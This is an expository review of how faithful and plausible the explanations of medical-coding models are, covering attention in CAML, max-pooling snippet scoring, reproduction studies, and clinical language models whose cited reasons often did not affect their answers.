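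Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained networks to assign codes from a set of 8,922 to hospital discharge summaries, which averaged about 1,500 words. One was a standard convolutional network with 500 four-word filters and max-pooling, which passes on the same n-grams for every code. Another, CAML, replaces max-pooling with attention. It takes a separate weighted average over all the n-grams in the summary for each code, so it can give more weight to different passages for different codes.

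For 100 predicted codes, a physician compared snippets from four methods without knowing which method had produced which. Each snippet was a four-word phrase with five words of context on either side. The methods were the two networks, logistic regression, and a search for the phrase most similar to the code's official description.

To find the max-pooling network's most important phrase for code k, Mullenbach and colleagues scored each selected n-gram i as follows:

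importance of n-gram i = Σ_j W_kj, summed over the filters j that selected n-gram i

This formula leaves out the pooled values. Suppose one filter, with an output weight of 0.5, selects a phrase with a value of 0.9. The phrase contributes 0.45 to the code's score. If two filters with weights of 0.4 select another phrase by default, each with a value of 0.1, it contributes only 0.08. The formula gives the first phrase 0.5 and the second 0.8, so the physician would see the second. Such default selections are probably common with 500 filters and a summary full of unrelated details.

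The table shows how many snippets the physician found informative. The last column comes from *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021), which reports an attempt to reproduce the count using 99 of the 100 examples.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative | Informative, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 | 54 |
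| match with the code's description | 48 | 20 | 48 |
| logistic regression | 41 | 18 | 43 |
| max-pooling network | 36 | 13 | 46 |

The record of which method had produced each snippet no longer existed, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues retrained or rebuilt the other methods and matched each one to the snippet it ranked highest. The max-pooling network then moved from last place to third. The matching was imperfect, but the original ten-point gap between the two networks was not strong evidence either, because it came from one physician and 100 codes.

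Even an exact count would measure only plausibility. In the original count, the search for phrases that match the code's description produced the largest number of informative snippets, although it doesn't use any of the networks. It also had an advantage because the researchers left out cases where it found no match. A snippet can also reflect what drove the network's prediction and still seem uninformative to a physician. For systolic heart failure, the max-pooling network's snippet included "starting hydralazine imdur". Doctors use both drugs to treat heart failure, so the network could have learned a real association, but the physician did not mark the snippet as informative.

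Wood-Doughty and colleagues then trained linear models to imitate a variant of CAML, and used the linear models' weights as explanations. They call these explanations faithful because the linear models' predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the variant's. But two models can make similar predictions while relying on different words that usually appear together, such as "pneumonia" and "antibiotics".

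Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) found no earlier study of medical coding that had tested whether its explanations were faithful. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, they ran such tests on a transformer. Multiplying each word's attention weight by a gradient-based score gave more faithful explanations than attention alone, and these explanations also matched the evidence that people had marked more closely.

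Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested CAML itself on newer hospital data. On average, 66.1% of the eight codes it ranked highest for each summary were correct. This fell to 54.8% when they deleted the 200 words with the most attention, about 14% of a summary, and to 48.4% when they kept only those words.

The attention weights therefore identified words that the network could use, but they missed much of the other text it could use instead. These results are hard to judge without a comparison with 200 random words. The test also counts correct codes, so it can miss changes in the network's incorrect predictions. Neither study tested the max-pooling network, so the faithfulness of its snippets is unknown.

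CAML's highlights were also implausible. They scored 3.1% against evidence a medically trained annotator had marked, on a scale where 100% means perfect agreement. This is partly because 200 words per code is far more than a person would highlight, and two annotators who marked some of the same summaries scored only 53% against each other. Evidence chosen by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 30.1%. Like the search for matching descriptions, Gemini used only the summary and the code, so its highlights can help someone check the code but can't explain why CAML predicted it.

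*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* describes a system that displays attention weights as a heatmap to help hospital coders follow its reasoning. However, *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a systematic review, notes that researchers still disagree about whether attention weights reflect how a model reaches its decision. A label such as "passages that may support this code" would be safer than "why the system chose this code", because it doesn't claim to explain the model's decision.

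Language models that give their reasons in words have a similar problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested which of the medical concepts cited by clinical models affected their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms did, compared with 31.8% of the cited anatomical terms, the most faithful category reported. In one case, the model cited the patient's unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, neither of which affected the answer. Heart abnormalities and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, did affect it. A doctor would probably find all four relevant, so reading the explanation would not reveal which ones the model had used.
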